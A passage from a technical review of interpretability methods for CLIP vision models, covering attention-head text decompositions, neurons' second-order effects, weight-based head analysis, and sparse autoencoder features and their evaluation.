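Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet images and measuring zero-shot accuracy. Averaging every MLP term in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 reduced accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points in ViT-B/16 and 1.7 in ViT-H/14. Averaging all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference. Most of the information that distinguishes images therefore enters the ViT-L/14 embedding through the 64 heads of its last four layers.

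Replacing a term with its average over images preserves any value that all images share, such as the one at coordinate 93 in ViT-B/32, so this experiment can't show where that value comes from. The nearly constant MLP terms could still supply much of it. To find the source, one could take coordinate 93 of each term in the same sum, average it over images and see which terms are large. Gandelsman and colleagues didn't break down single coordinates in this way.

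### Finding words for a head

Their algorithm, TextSpan, chooses a short list of texts that account for how a head's contribution varies between images. It starts with the head's contributions to many images and with 3,498 image descriptions that the researchers generated with ChatGPT. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take the dot product of each description's embedding with the head's contribution to every image, and choose the description whose dot products vary most.
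2. Remove the chosen direction from all the head's contributions.
3. Remove it from the remaining descriptions too, so that the next choice has to explain something new.

Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the candidate texts are "red" at (1, 0), "bright" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). The variance of the contributions is 9 along "red", 6.12 along "bright" and 1 along "round", so the algorithm chooses "red" first. After it removes the "red" direction, the variance is 0.36 for "bright" and still 1 for "round", so it chooses "round" second, although "bright" had the higher variance at first.

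The lists for some heads in ViT-L/14 have an obvious theme:

| Layer and head | Among the first texts chosen | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 8 | the letters V, F, D, T and X | letters |
| 22, head 1 | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval | shapes |
| 23, head 10 | six subjects, four people, the number 3 | counting |
| 21, head 11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro | places in the world |
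| 21, head 3 | timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes, Andorra | unclear |

Several heads can share a theme. For example, at least four of the 64 have lists that are mostly colours. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Basile and colleagues also found late-layer heads that respond to letters. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no clear role. Such a head may have no coherent function, the pool may lack a description that fits it, or it may make sense only together with other heads.

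With 60 texts per head and everything outside these 64 heads replaced by its average, accuracy was 72.77%. This supports the texts less than it seems to, because each head's value and output matrices confine its contribution to about 64 dimensions, and 60 directions cover nearly all of them. Better evidence is that the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

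### Removing heads that respond to location

The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of water birds and land birds onto water or land backgrounds. Models often classify the background instead of the bird. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by reading their lists, then replaced the direct contributions of all the location heads with averages. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-L/14.

| Bird and background | Original | Location heads averaged |
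|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Water bird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Land bird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Land bird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Accuracy rose on images with misleading backgrounds and hardly changed on the others. We would expect this selective change if the label is correct, and the bird labels don't depend on CLIP's own text encoder.

An improvement alone would be weaker evidence, because removing heads can help for other reasons. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that ablating a single head in a CLIP model can raise average recall in image-text retrieval by up to 1.2%. Averaging ten random heads in ViT-L/14 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 57.7% in the best of five trials, still well below 72.9%. The result was also weaker in ViT-H/14, where worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3% and accuracy for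 water birds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

### Which patches raise a score

Adding the contributions by patch instead of by head gives a map of where in the image a caption's score comes from. Gandelsman and colleagues used these maps to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the object. They labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tested. Intersection over union, averaged over object and background, was 54.5%, compared with 47.5%.

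A map can also show how much each image patch contributes to the match between one head and one text. For a photograph containing the Eiffel Tower, the text that best matched a location head's contribution was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to that match. This supports the head's location label for that image, though a head that responds to landmarks in general could produce the same result.

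### The effect of a neuron through later attention

MLP layers directly add almost nothing to the embedding that distinguishes one image from another. Yet their neurons can respond to recognisable subjects, as Goh and colleagues found in CLIP's ResNets, so the neurons must affect the embedding through later layers. Fixing a neuron at its average and measuring how the embedding changes can underestimate the neuron's role, because other neurons often encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for the loss.

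Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measured one kind of path. A neuron changes a token, a later attention head passes the change to the class token, and the projection takes it to the embedding. Write $a_i$ for the neuron's activation at token $i$ and $w$ for its output weights. Leaving out layer normalisation, which they include in their experiments, the neuron's second-order effect is

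$$\phi = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h}\;\sum_{i}\;\big(a_i\,p_{l',h,i}\big)\;W^\top M_{l',h}\,w$$

Everything outside the brackets depends only on the weights, so each pair of a neuron and a later head pushes the embedding along one fixed line. The part in brackets depends on the image and determines how far the embedding moves along that line.

They worked mainly with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, whose 12 layers they number from 0. The neurons in layers 8 to 10 had the largest effects. For layer 9, they compared the second-order effects with the total change caused by averaging the neurons' activations:

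| Effect of layer 9 neurons | ImageNet accuracy after averaging the effect | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Total, including compensation by later layers | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order only | 29.6% | 48.2% |

The unaltered model scored 63.3% in An and colleagues' tests. Averaging only the second-order effects lowers the score more because the later layers cannot compensate.

A single direction accounts for 48.2% of the variance in a typical neuron's effect. Only two attention layers with 12 heads each follow layer 9, so the effect of a neuron there combines at most 24 directions. If the variance were spread evenly over 24 perpendicular directions, each would account for about 4%. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every neuron's effect in a layer with its average plus a multiple of its main direction, accuracy fell by a negligible amount, so classification hardly depended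 on the remaining variance.

In a CLIP ResNet, only the attention-pooling layer follows the last convolutional neurons. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) examined each pair of one of these neurons and an attention head in the pooling layer. They found that few pairs contribute much to the output, and that some pairs are still polysemantic but represent narrower concepts than the neuron does.

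### How often a neuron matters

Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this by replacing each neuron's effect with its average value. Accuracy barely changed when they did this on all images except those where the effect was largest, but it dropped sharply when they did it only on the 100 images with the largest effects.

The same pattern appears when looking at individual images. In the paper's examples, between 29 and 59 of the 3,072 neurons in layer 9 had an effect on a given image that ranked in that neuron's top 2%. These rare effects occur in the same model as the outlier at coordinate 93.

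### Several words for one neuron

Because a neuron's main direction $r$ lies in the space that images and texts share, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it by a weighted sum of text embeddings:

$$r \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\,t_j$$

Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the texts by repeatedly adding the one that best matches the still unexplained part of $r$ and recalculating all the weights each time. The candidate texts were either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 descriptions of ImageNet classes.

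| Neuron in layer 9 | Words with the largest weights | Among the chosen descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes, extreme weather |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | lime garnish, melting popsicle |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | stretch limousine, pinstriped suit, a Bullmastiff's neck folds |
| 974 | runners, races, expiration; dolphin (negative) | hammerhead shark; a race, a running dog (both negative) |

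Neuron 4 seems to have one theme, winter. Neuron 2914 has large effects on images of both cars and boats, and its descriptions also include suits and dogs. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that neurons are polysemantic.

The lists for neuron 974 contrast racing with sea animals, but racing is positive in one list and negative in the other. This is probably because $r$ is a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, so a word's sign alone doesn't show whether the neuron raises or lowers that word's score.

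The number of words used to describe a neuron also doesn't reliably indicate how many meanings it has. Bringing accuracy close to the original took 128 texts per neuron. Any 128 independent directions in a 512-dimensional space capture a quarter of a random vector's squared length on average, and choosing them by searching 30,000 words will capture considerably more. A random direction would therefore also yield a long list of words. Decomposing random directions in the same way would show how many of the words reflect the neuron.

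Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the words predict mistakes. For two classes such as dog and deer, they took the 100 neurons that most affected the choice between the two and found the words that pushed towards "deer". A language model wrote descriptions of scenes that combined those words with a dog, and an image generator drew them. The researchers then removed pictures that contained a deer or lacked a dog.

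| Picture of | Mistaken for | Using the neurons' words | Using random neurons | Using words closest to the class difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 of 100 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship | Car | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Car | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the pictures failed to fool CLIP, but the neurons' words worked better than the alternatives in every row. The words therefore contain information about CLIP's errors that a search of text embeddings alone would miss. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one neuron, because each picture changes many of them.

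Neurons' activation maps can also be used to locate objects. Averaging the maps of the 200 neurons whose directions best matched a class name, positively or negatively, labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for the earlier patch maps in the same test. The second-order effect does not include a neuron's influence on queries and keys, which can change where later heads attend.

### Reading head weights without images

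TextSpan gives a whole head one list. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that reweighting whole heads leaves their internal structure unchanged. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, divide each head into parts with a method they call SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). It applies singular value decomposition, which Crabbé and colleagues used on the zero-shot classifier, to a head's matrix $M$:

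$$M = \sum_k s_k\,v_k u_k^\top$$

If a token has a component along the input direction $u_k$, the head adds a vector along the output direction $v_k$, with strength $s_k$. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs, so the last four layers have 4,096. Gentile and colleagues project each output direction into the embedding space and match it to phrases from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries.

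The decomposition uses only weights, so a subject missing from a photograph collection can't cause a head to be mislabeled. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* explains that the text matching does use images in one step, where it subtracts the average image embedding of 12 million captioned images to reduce the modality gap.

In one head of the last layer, the strongest output direction matched "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The next directions matched purple, blue and orange. Other heads had directions for leather and paper, for indoor and outdoor locations, or for letters of the alphabet. One direction matched "two girls", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests the number two more than any object. The supplement also reports colour heads in ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14.

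The colour head's second and third pairs are harder to interpret. The second has an input direction labelled "orange" and an output direction labelled "purple", and the third has "yellow" as input and "blue" as output. Gentile and colleagues count these as agreement because both directions concern colour. But taken literally, the second pair's labels would mean that orange in a patch moves the embedding towards purple.

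### How the phrases are chosen and tested

SITH's matching algorithm allows only positive weights and rewards phrases that resemble those already chosen. If $r$ is the unexplained part of the direction, $t_i$ a candidate phrase and $S$ the set chosen so far, the score is

$$r\cdot t_i + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} t_i\cdot t_j$$

The second term makes the lists easier to read, but it can hide a direction's second meaning. Take a direction made of 0.97 "red" and 0.24 "dog", with the two phrases perpendicular. The algorithm chooses "red" first, leaving 0.24 "dog". With $\lambda$ = 0.3, "dog" then scores 0.24, while a phrase such as "scarlet", with a cosine of 0.9 to "red" and 0 to "dog", scores 0.27. The algorithm therefore chooses "scarlet", although it accounts for none of the remaining "dog" part.

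Gentile and colleagues asked a language model to rate how coherent each list of phrases was, and measured the cosine between each direction and its reconstruction. Removing the coherence term made the reconstructions more accurate but the lists less coherent. Some directions therefore contain more than one theme, or something that no phrase describes. Even 50 phrases did not reconstruct every direction perfectly.

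Gentile and colleagues tested the labels against CLIP's behaviour in two further ways. They replaced all the output directions in the last layer with their reconstructions, which barely reduced zero-shot accuracy on several datasets. They also retrieved the four images whose class tokens best matched each direction and had a vision-language model rate how well the images fitted the phrases. The ratings were high, especially in the last layer, but the top rating required only two of the four images to show the same listed concept.

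The researchers tested the labels by changing the strengths of the labelled directions. For Waterbirds, a language model identified the directions whose phrases described backgrounds, and the researchers set those directions' strengths to zero. For the other datasets in the table, they strengthened directions whose phrases related to the task and weakened the rest.

| Accuracy | Original | Edited by label | Edited at random |
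|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all images | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9% | 70.6% | 45.1% |
| Flower species | 76.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |
| Aircraft models | 36.6% | 36.9% | 36.3% |
| Textures | 50.1% | 50.9% | 49.9% |

The Waterbirds result is strong evidence that the labels identify background information. Removing whole heads in the same way gave 68.0% accuracy on the worst group, so the finer division helped a little. The finer division didn't beat the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues reached by averaging heads instead of zeroing them.

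The other gains were at most one point. An attempt to suppress violent and sexual content had little effect. With unsafe captions as queries, the safe image appeared among the first ten results in 29.5% of searches, up from 29.3%. With unsafe images as queries, the safe caption appeared in 40.4%, up from 38.9%. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Either the labels missed many relevant directions, or the same information also reaches the embedding by other routes.

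### Directions without words

A direction halfway between two perpendicular text embeddings has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so either text alone would look like an excellent match even though the direction mixes two concepts. Singular vectors can also mix concepts because they have to be perpendicular, while the features in a network with superposition need not be. If a head adds "red" and "striped" with equal strength, any rotation of the two directions within their plane is an equally valid decomposition, so the singular vectors may not be the directions that people would name.

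A text match can also miss visual properties that have no ready name, such as a particular kind of edge or a spatial arrangement, and the algorithms still return the nearest available phrases. SITH's reconstructions were worse in earlier layers. Gentile and colleagues suggest this is because ConceptNet has few words for low-level features and the final projection fits the tokens of earlier layers less well.

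Images can describe a direction when the words for it are missing. Gandelsman and colleagues compared photographs using only one head's contribution to each embedding. For the same starting photograph, the closest matches were black-and-white objects when they used a colour head and pictures with two objects when they used a counting head. Zimmermann and colleagues' test for neurons would also suit these directions, since it doesn't require a name for what the images share.

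## Sparse features learned from CLIP's activations

Even if every CLIP coordinate mixes several concepts, each concept may have its own direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for these by learning a long list of directions and rebuilding each embedding from only a few of them. Whether the learned directions are easier to interpret than the raw coordinates depends heavily on how interpretability is measured. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement of about ten times or more. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no improvement for images and a decline for texts.

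| Measure (higher is better) | CLIP model | Raw coordinates | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score, average | ViT-L/14 | 0.0135 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Extra similarity of the top images | ViT-B/32 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Extra similarity of the top texts | ViT-B/32 | 0.451 | 0.244 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the first measure treats raw coordinates.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

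An SAE's encoder turns an embedding $x$ into a list of strengths $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds up learned directions $d_k$ in those strengths:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W^\top(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

The entries of $z$ are the SAE's features, and there are usually more of them than coordinates in $x$. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

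The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that raises the loss for every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. A top-k SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Pach and colleagues used a version that keeps an average of 20 per image over a batch, so a complicated image can use more features than a plain one.

Suppose an embedding has four numbers before it is divided by its length. "Dog" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), "snow" has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), and every image embedding has −6 as its fourth number.

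| Image | Embedding | Dog strength | Snow strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 3, 4, 0, −6 | 5 | 0 |
| Snowy field | 3, 0, 4, −6 | 0 | 5 |
| Dog in snow | 6, 4, 4, −6 | 5 | 5 |

The first coordinate is 3 for both a dog and snow, so it can't distinguish them, but an SAE can. Its encoder could multiply the second and third coordinates by 1.25 to get the dog and snow strengths, respectively, and its decoder would then rebuild all three embeddings exactly. These directions are better than the raw axes under both sparsity rules. The indoor dog needs two active features with a total strength of 7 along the axes, but only one with a strength of 5 along the dog direction.

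If the bias $b$ is (0, 0, 0, −6), the encoder subtracts the constant −6 before it computes feature strengths, and the decoder adds it back. Without the bias, the SAE would need a feature pointing along the negative fourth axis that is active for every image. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that researchers usually set the bias to a kind of median of the training embeddings. The bias therefore captures most of a value like the one at coordinate 93 in ViT-B/32, and the features describe how each image deviates from the bias.

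### What the monosemanticity score measures

To score a unit, Pach and colleagues rescale its values over a large set of images so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Write $a_n$ for the rescaled value of image *n*, and $s_{nm}$ for the cosine similarity of images *n* and *m* according to a separate model, DINOv2. The score is the average similarity of all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

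$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}$$

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A rarely active feature could then never score near 1, as some do, so the published figures presumably come from the weighted average.)

The figures below are for the final embedding of ViT-L/14. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small group of features has to reconstruct the embedding alone, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on.

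| Units | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 768 raw coordinates | 0.0135 | 0.01 (rounded) |
| 768 learned features | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 3,072 learned features | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 49,152 learned features | 0.13 | 1.00 |

An SAE with no more features than the embedding has coordinates still scores far higher than those coordinates do, so the gain doesn't come only from having more units. Features that score around 0.9 also look convincing. One responds to close-up pictures of koalas and another to hockey.

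The score for raw coordinates shows that they are not sparse, but it depends very little on their top images. A raw coordinate takes some value for every image, and after rescaling most of these values will be somewhere near 0.5. With 50,000 images, the pairs formed by the 16 most activating ones then have less than a millionth of the total weight. Even if all 16 were photographs of the same dog, the score would barely differ from the average similarity of any two images. Consistent with this, the scores of the 768 coordinates have a standard deviation of only 0.0002. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model instead of DINOv2, raw coordinates scored 0.48, which is about the average cosine between unrelated images in CLIP.

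The score also rises when the SAE is sparser. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the reconstruction explained only 31% of the variance. With 50 active features, the average fell to 0.07, while the reconstruction explained 75% of the variance.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against people's judgements. They showed 71 people 1,000 pairs of image sets, each set containing the 16 images that most activated one unit, and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was about 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. The average learned feature scores about 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the average raw coordinate, a difference at which people agreed with the score only about two-thirds of the time. The units in this study included raw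 coordinates, so the same answers could be used to measure how often people prefer a learned feature's images to a raw coordinate's, which would be a better comparison than the scores.

Yan and colleagues avoid the problem with raw coordinates by taking the same number of top images for every unit. They use a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels to measure how much more alike these images are than random ones. The top images were 11.3% more alike than random ones for a raw coordinate and 12.0% for a learned feature. Their SAE was small, with 1,024 features for 512 coordinates, and they trained it on images and texts together, which may have limited its performance. A small network with non-negative outputs, trained to match images to captions, did better, reaching 16.1% for images and 59.2% for texts. It extends the method of Wang and colleagues. Qin and colleagues similarly report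 that the coordinates of their CLIP model, which is sparse from the start of training, scored higher than publicly available SAEs for ordinary CLIP on three measures of interpretability.

There is good evidence that some learned features are far more specific than we would expect any raw coordinate to be, but much weaker evidence that a typical feature is easier to interpret than a typical coordinate.

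### Trained and untrained autoencoders

An SAE with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing about CLIP. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, applied this control to several existing measures. No measure reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, and the monosemanticity score differed little between the two. One likely reason is that a random direction with a high cut-off also selects images whose embeddings lie close together, so its top images look alike even though the direction has no special role in the model.

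Klotz and colleagues developed a test for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features based on labels that people gave to images, such as the markings on a bird. For each label, they search for a small set of features where at least one is active when the label applies and none is active otherwise. They allow several features because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A larger dictionary (the list of learned directions) will contain more good matches by luck, so they subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets with the same search.

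They also made pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped belly. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the features matched to stripes should switch on and those matched to a plain belly should switch off. This test is stricter than looking at top images because a feature that responds only to the backgrounds where striped birds live would fail it. Both of their measures distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, so trained SAEs capture something about labelled concepts that random directions miss.

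*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports less encouraging results from comparing, by eye, existing SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 with random SAEs of the same design. To avoid judging features only by their best examples, the researchers looked at images from the top of each feature's range and from the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from random features was not always sharp. These layers are inside the encoder, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the final embedding.

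The same paper has firmer numbers for a language model, Gemma-2-2B. An SAE explained 85% of the variance with a trained decoder and 43% with the decoder's directions frozen at random. But the accuracy of predicting a property of the text from the single best feature fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. A feature that predicts a concept fairly well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the direction the model uses.

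Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the usual measures agree with one another. They also adapted a procedure first used on language models. A language model is given captions of image patches and a feature's activation on each patch, and it writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses that description to predict the feature's activations on other images. They checked this procedure in a study with people. The usual measures did not correlate with the procedure's scores or with each other. The experiments used DINOv2, SigLIP, which is closely related to CLIP, and an ordinary vision transformer, but did not include CLIP itself.

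### Directions taken from words

Someone has to label a learned direction after the SAE has found it. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024), the directions have names from the start, because they are CLIP's embeddings of words. The list contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, after removal of near-duplicates. The method subtracts the average image from the image embedding and the average word from each word embedding, and divides each by its length again. With $C$ for the matrix of word directions and $x$ for the centred image, it finds the weights that minimise

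$$\lVert Cw-x\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_k w_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0$$

A typical image yields a list of 5 to 20 words. Subtracting the average image embedding has the same effect as the bias in an SAE, so a coordinate that is large for every image doesn't affect the choice of words. Bhalla and colleagues found that the subtraction was necessary for good results on all three of their measures.

The method doesn't allow negative weights, because "not a tiger" describes very little. Allowing negative weights made the reconstruction slightly more accurate but added words for things that weren't in the picture. Even opposites such as "day" and "night" did not point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. This is another reason not to interpret a large negative coordinate as the opposite of a concept.

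The method depends on embeddings behaving roughly like sums. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to approximate the combined image's embedding with a weighted sum of the original two. The best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the ideal of 0.5 each. The cosine similarity between the sum and the true embedding was 0.76, so the sum failed to capture a good deal of the embedding.

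Word lists kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and more of it than lists of random or learned directions of the same length. But they reconstructed the embedding itself poorly, often no better than random directions did. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the meaning of an image and leave out "noise". That may be partly right, but zero-shot classification compares an image with sentences, so it favors a reconstruction made of word embeddings regardless of what else the original embedding contains. The words could be leaving out visual properties that are hard to describe in one or two words.

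The lists led to discoveries that people could check. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, the words included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation images showed purple flowers. For the class "woman" in CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common words, and at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. Removing the words for glasses from photographs of celebrities lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. One would expect this selective change if the words carry the information they name.

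### Steering with a learned feature

If a feature stands for pencils, raising it should make a system that uses CLIP respond as if the image contained pencils. Pach and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, a language model that receives image tokens from CLIP's encoder. They trained an SAE on tokens from layer 22, replaced the tokens with the SAE's reconstruction, and set one feature to a chosen value in every token. Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, LLaVA at first wrote about love and the colour white. As they raised a feature that responds to pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually described only pencils. When they set a feature for knives to negative values, LLaVA's description of a photograph no longer mentioned the knives in it but still included the strawberries and the cutting board.

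They also measured the effect of steering many features. They asked LLaVA to describe an image in one word, then averaged the CLIP similarity between that word and the 16 images that most activate the steered feature.

| Input | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| Random ImageNet images | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For comparison, a random image and class name had a similarity of 0.185, and a matching image and class name 0.283. The steered word was therefore usually related to the feature's images. But the table compares steering only with no steering, and pushing the tokens far along almost any direction might produce words related to the images at the end of that direction. Random directions would be a better control. The white-image test also used the first 1,000 features, which in a Matryoshka SAE tend to be the broad ones that contribute most to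 the reconstruction.

An image generator can show a feature's effect on the final embedding more directly, by drawing a picture from the changed embedding. Researchers did this with an SAE trained on a large OpenCLIP model's 1,280-dimensional embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images. They raised one feature at a time in a standard embedding and added back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. A person judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen features clearly produced the intended change, such as three of something or an American robin. Because the sample was random, this is better evidence than a set of selected successes. However, the features were raised to 7.5 times the highest activation in the real embeddings, so the pictures may not show what a normal value contributes to an ordinary photograph. Many of the most active features concerned image borders, compression artefacts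 and small differences in light.

### Which features affect a prediction

A feature can be easy to recognise and still have no effect on which caption CLIP chooses. Comparing its direction with the embeddings of class names may not reveal what it does. One informal attempt took features from an SAE trained inside CLIP's encoder, projected them into the shared space, and compared them with "A photo of a …" for every ImageNet class. This gave no useful descriptions with either the SAE's encoder or decoder directions. The attempt took less than a day, so a better version might have worked.

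Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, instead estimate how much each feature contributes to the score of a particular image and caption. They worked with the class token after the last layer, just before the final normalisation and projection. If $y$ is the cosine and $a_j$ the strength of feature *j*, the effect of removing the feature is approximately

$$y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \;\approx\; a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

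If a feature has a strength of 4 and each extra unit raises the cosine by 0.005, removing it should lower the cosine by about 0.02. When Dreyer and colleagues removed features in the order of these estimates, scores fell faster than when they ranked features only by how closely their directions matched the caption's. That ranking ignores how strongly the image activates a feature and how the feature changes the embedding's length. Each estimate covers one caption, so a feature that raises the scores of all captions equally can look important even though it doesn't affect their order.

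For ViT-L/14, 17,455 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active on at least 20 images. Most had low clarity, meaning their top images were not especially alike. Clarity correlated at 0.75 with how strongly a feature responded to its top images, so the strongest features were usually the easiest to understand. The features received 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for the tokens' principal components. This comparison favours the SAE because the class token has only 1,024 channels, and therefore at most 1,024 principal components to label.

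The estimates showed more than 220 cases in which a feature raised the score of the wrong class. The causes included words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, and objects that often appear together.

The most convincing case comes from a version of CLIP for photographs of skin. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to recognise melanoma, and found that a feature labelled as reddish background pushed it towards "not melanoma". When they added red to the photographs, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9% and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if the label is correct. They then retrained the classifier with random amounts of this feature's direction added to the embeddings, and the same change in colour lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of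 21. The colour test supports the label, and the retraining shows that the direction contributes to the classifier's response to redness.

### Features for images, texts and both

Yan and colleagues trained one SAE on both image and text embeddings to see which features belong to each. For feature *k*, they compare its activation by an image with its activation by the matching caption:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{z^{\text{image}}_{ik}}{z^{\text{image}}_{ik}+z^{\text{text}}_{ik}}$$

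A feature active only for images scores 1, and one active only for texts scores 0. A feature counts as image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and shared otherwise. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule puts about 16% of features in each outer group, however small the differences are. The labels therefore rank features relative to one another and don't establish that CLIP has three separate kinds of features.

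The following examples, drawn from a few randomly selected features in each group, are plausible as concepts. One image-dominant feature responded to repeated patterns in various shapes and colours, and another to objects that were partly ocean blue. One text-dominant feature responded to captions about happy couples, and another to captions expressing strong emotion, with exclamation marks and words such as "terrifying". Some shared features responded to outdoor scenery or to people taking part in activities.

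Yan and colleagues also removed each group from embeddings of men and women and measured the probability of the original gender label.

| Input | Unchanged | Without image-dominant features | Without text-dominant features | Without random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.834 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Texts | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.639 | 0.699 |

In both rows, removing the matching group does more damage than removing random features, though the extra loss for images is only 3 points.

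The modality gap complicates this kind of SAE because image and text embeddings have different averages, and a single bias can absorb only one. Some features may therefore have to be active for every image or every text just to account for the difference. Such a feature would score near 1 or 0 on the ratio without representing anything in particular, much like coordinate 93. Subtracting separate averages for images and texts first, as Bhalla and colleagues do, would remove most of this effect. How features divide between images and texts also depends on the model, since Qin and colleagues found that most features in their large sparse CLIP responded to both.

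### Features that depend on context

Ro and colleagues divide features by how much the location of their activity depends on the rest of the image. A feature that responds to fur, for example, should stay on the fur even when its surroundings change. They trained SAEs on patch tokens from CLIP's last layer, so their features describe patches and not the final embedding. For each feature, they took the five images that activate it most, made the same shifted crops as in their test of high-norm tokens, and measured how far the feature's activity moved between crops.

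In ViT-L/14, 27,887 of the 32,768 features stayed in place and the other 4,881 moved. The two groups responded very differently to outlier tokens, the few patch tokens with extremely large norms.

| ViT-L/14 features | Activation on ordinary tokens | Activation on outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 52.4 | 25.4 |
| Context-dependent | 2.7 | 171.6 |

Ro and colleagues interpret the context-dependent features as carrying information about the whole image. To test the role of each group of features, they subtracted its part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained a linear classifier on what was left. The table gives the classifier's ImageNet accuracy.

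| Model | Unchanged | Context-dependent features removed | Stable features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
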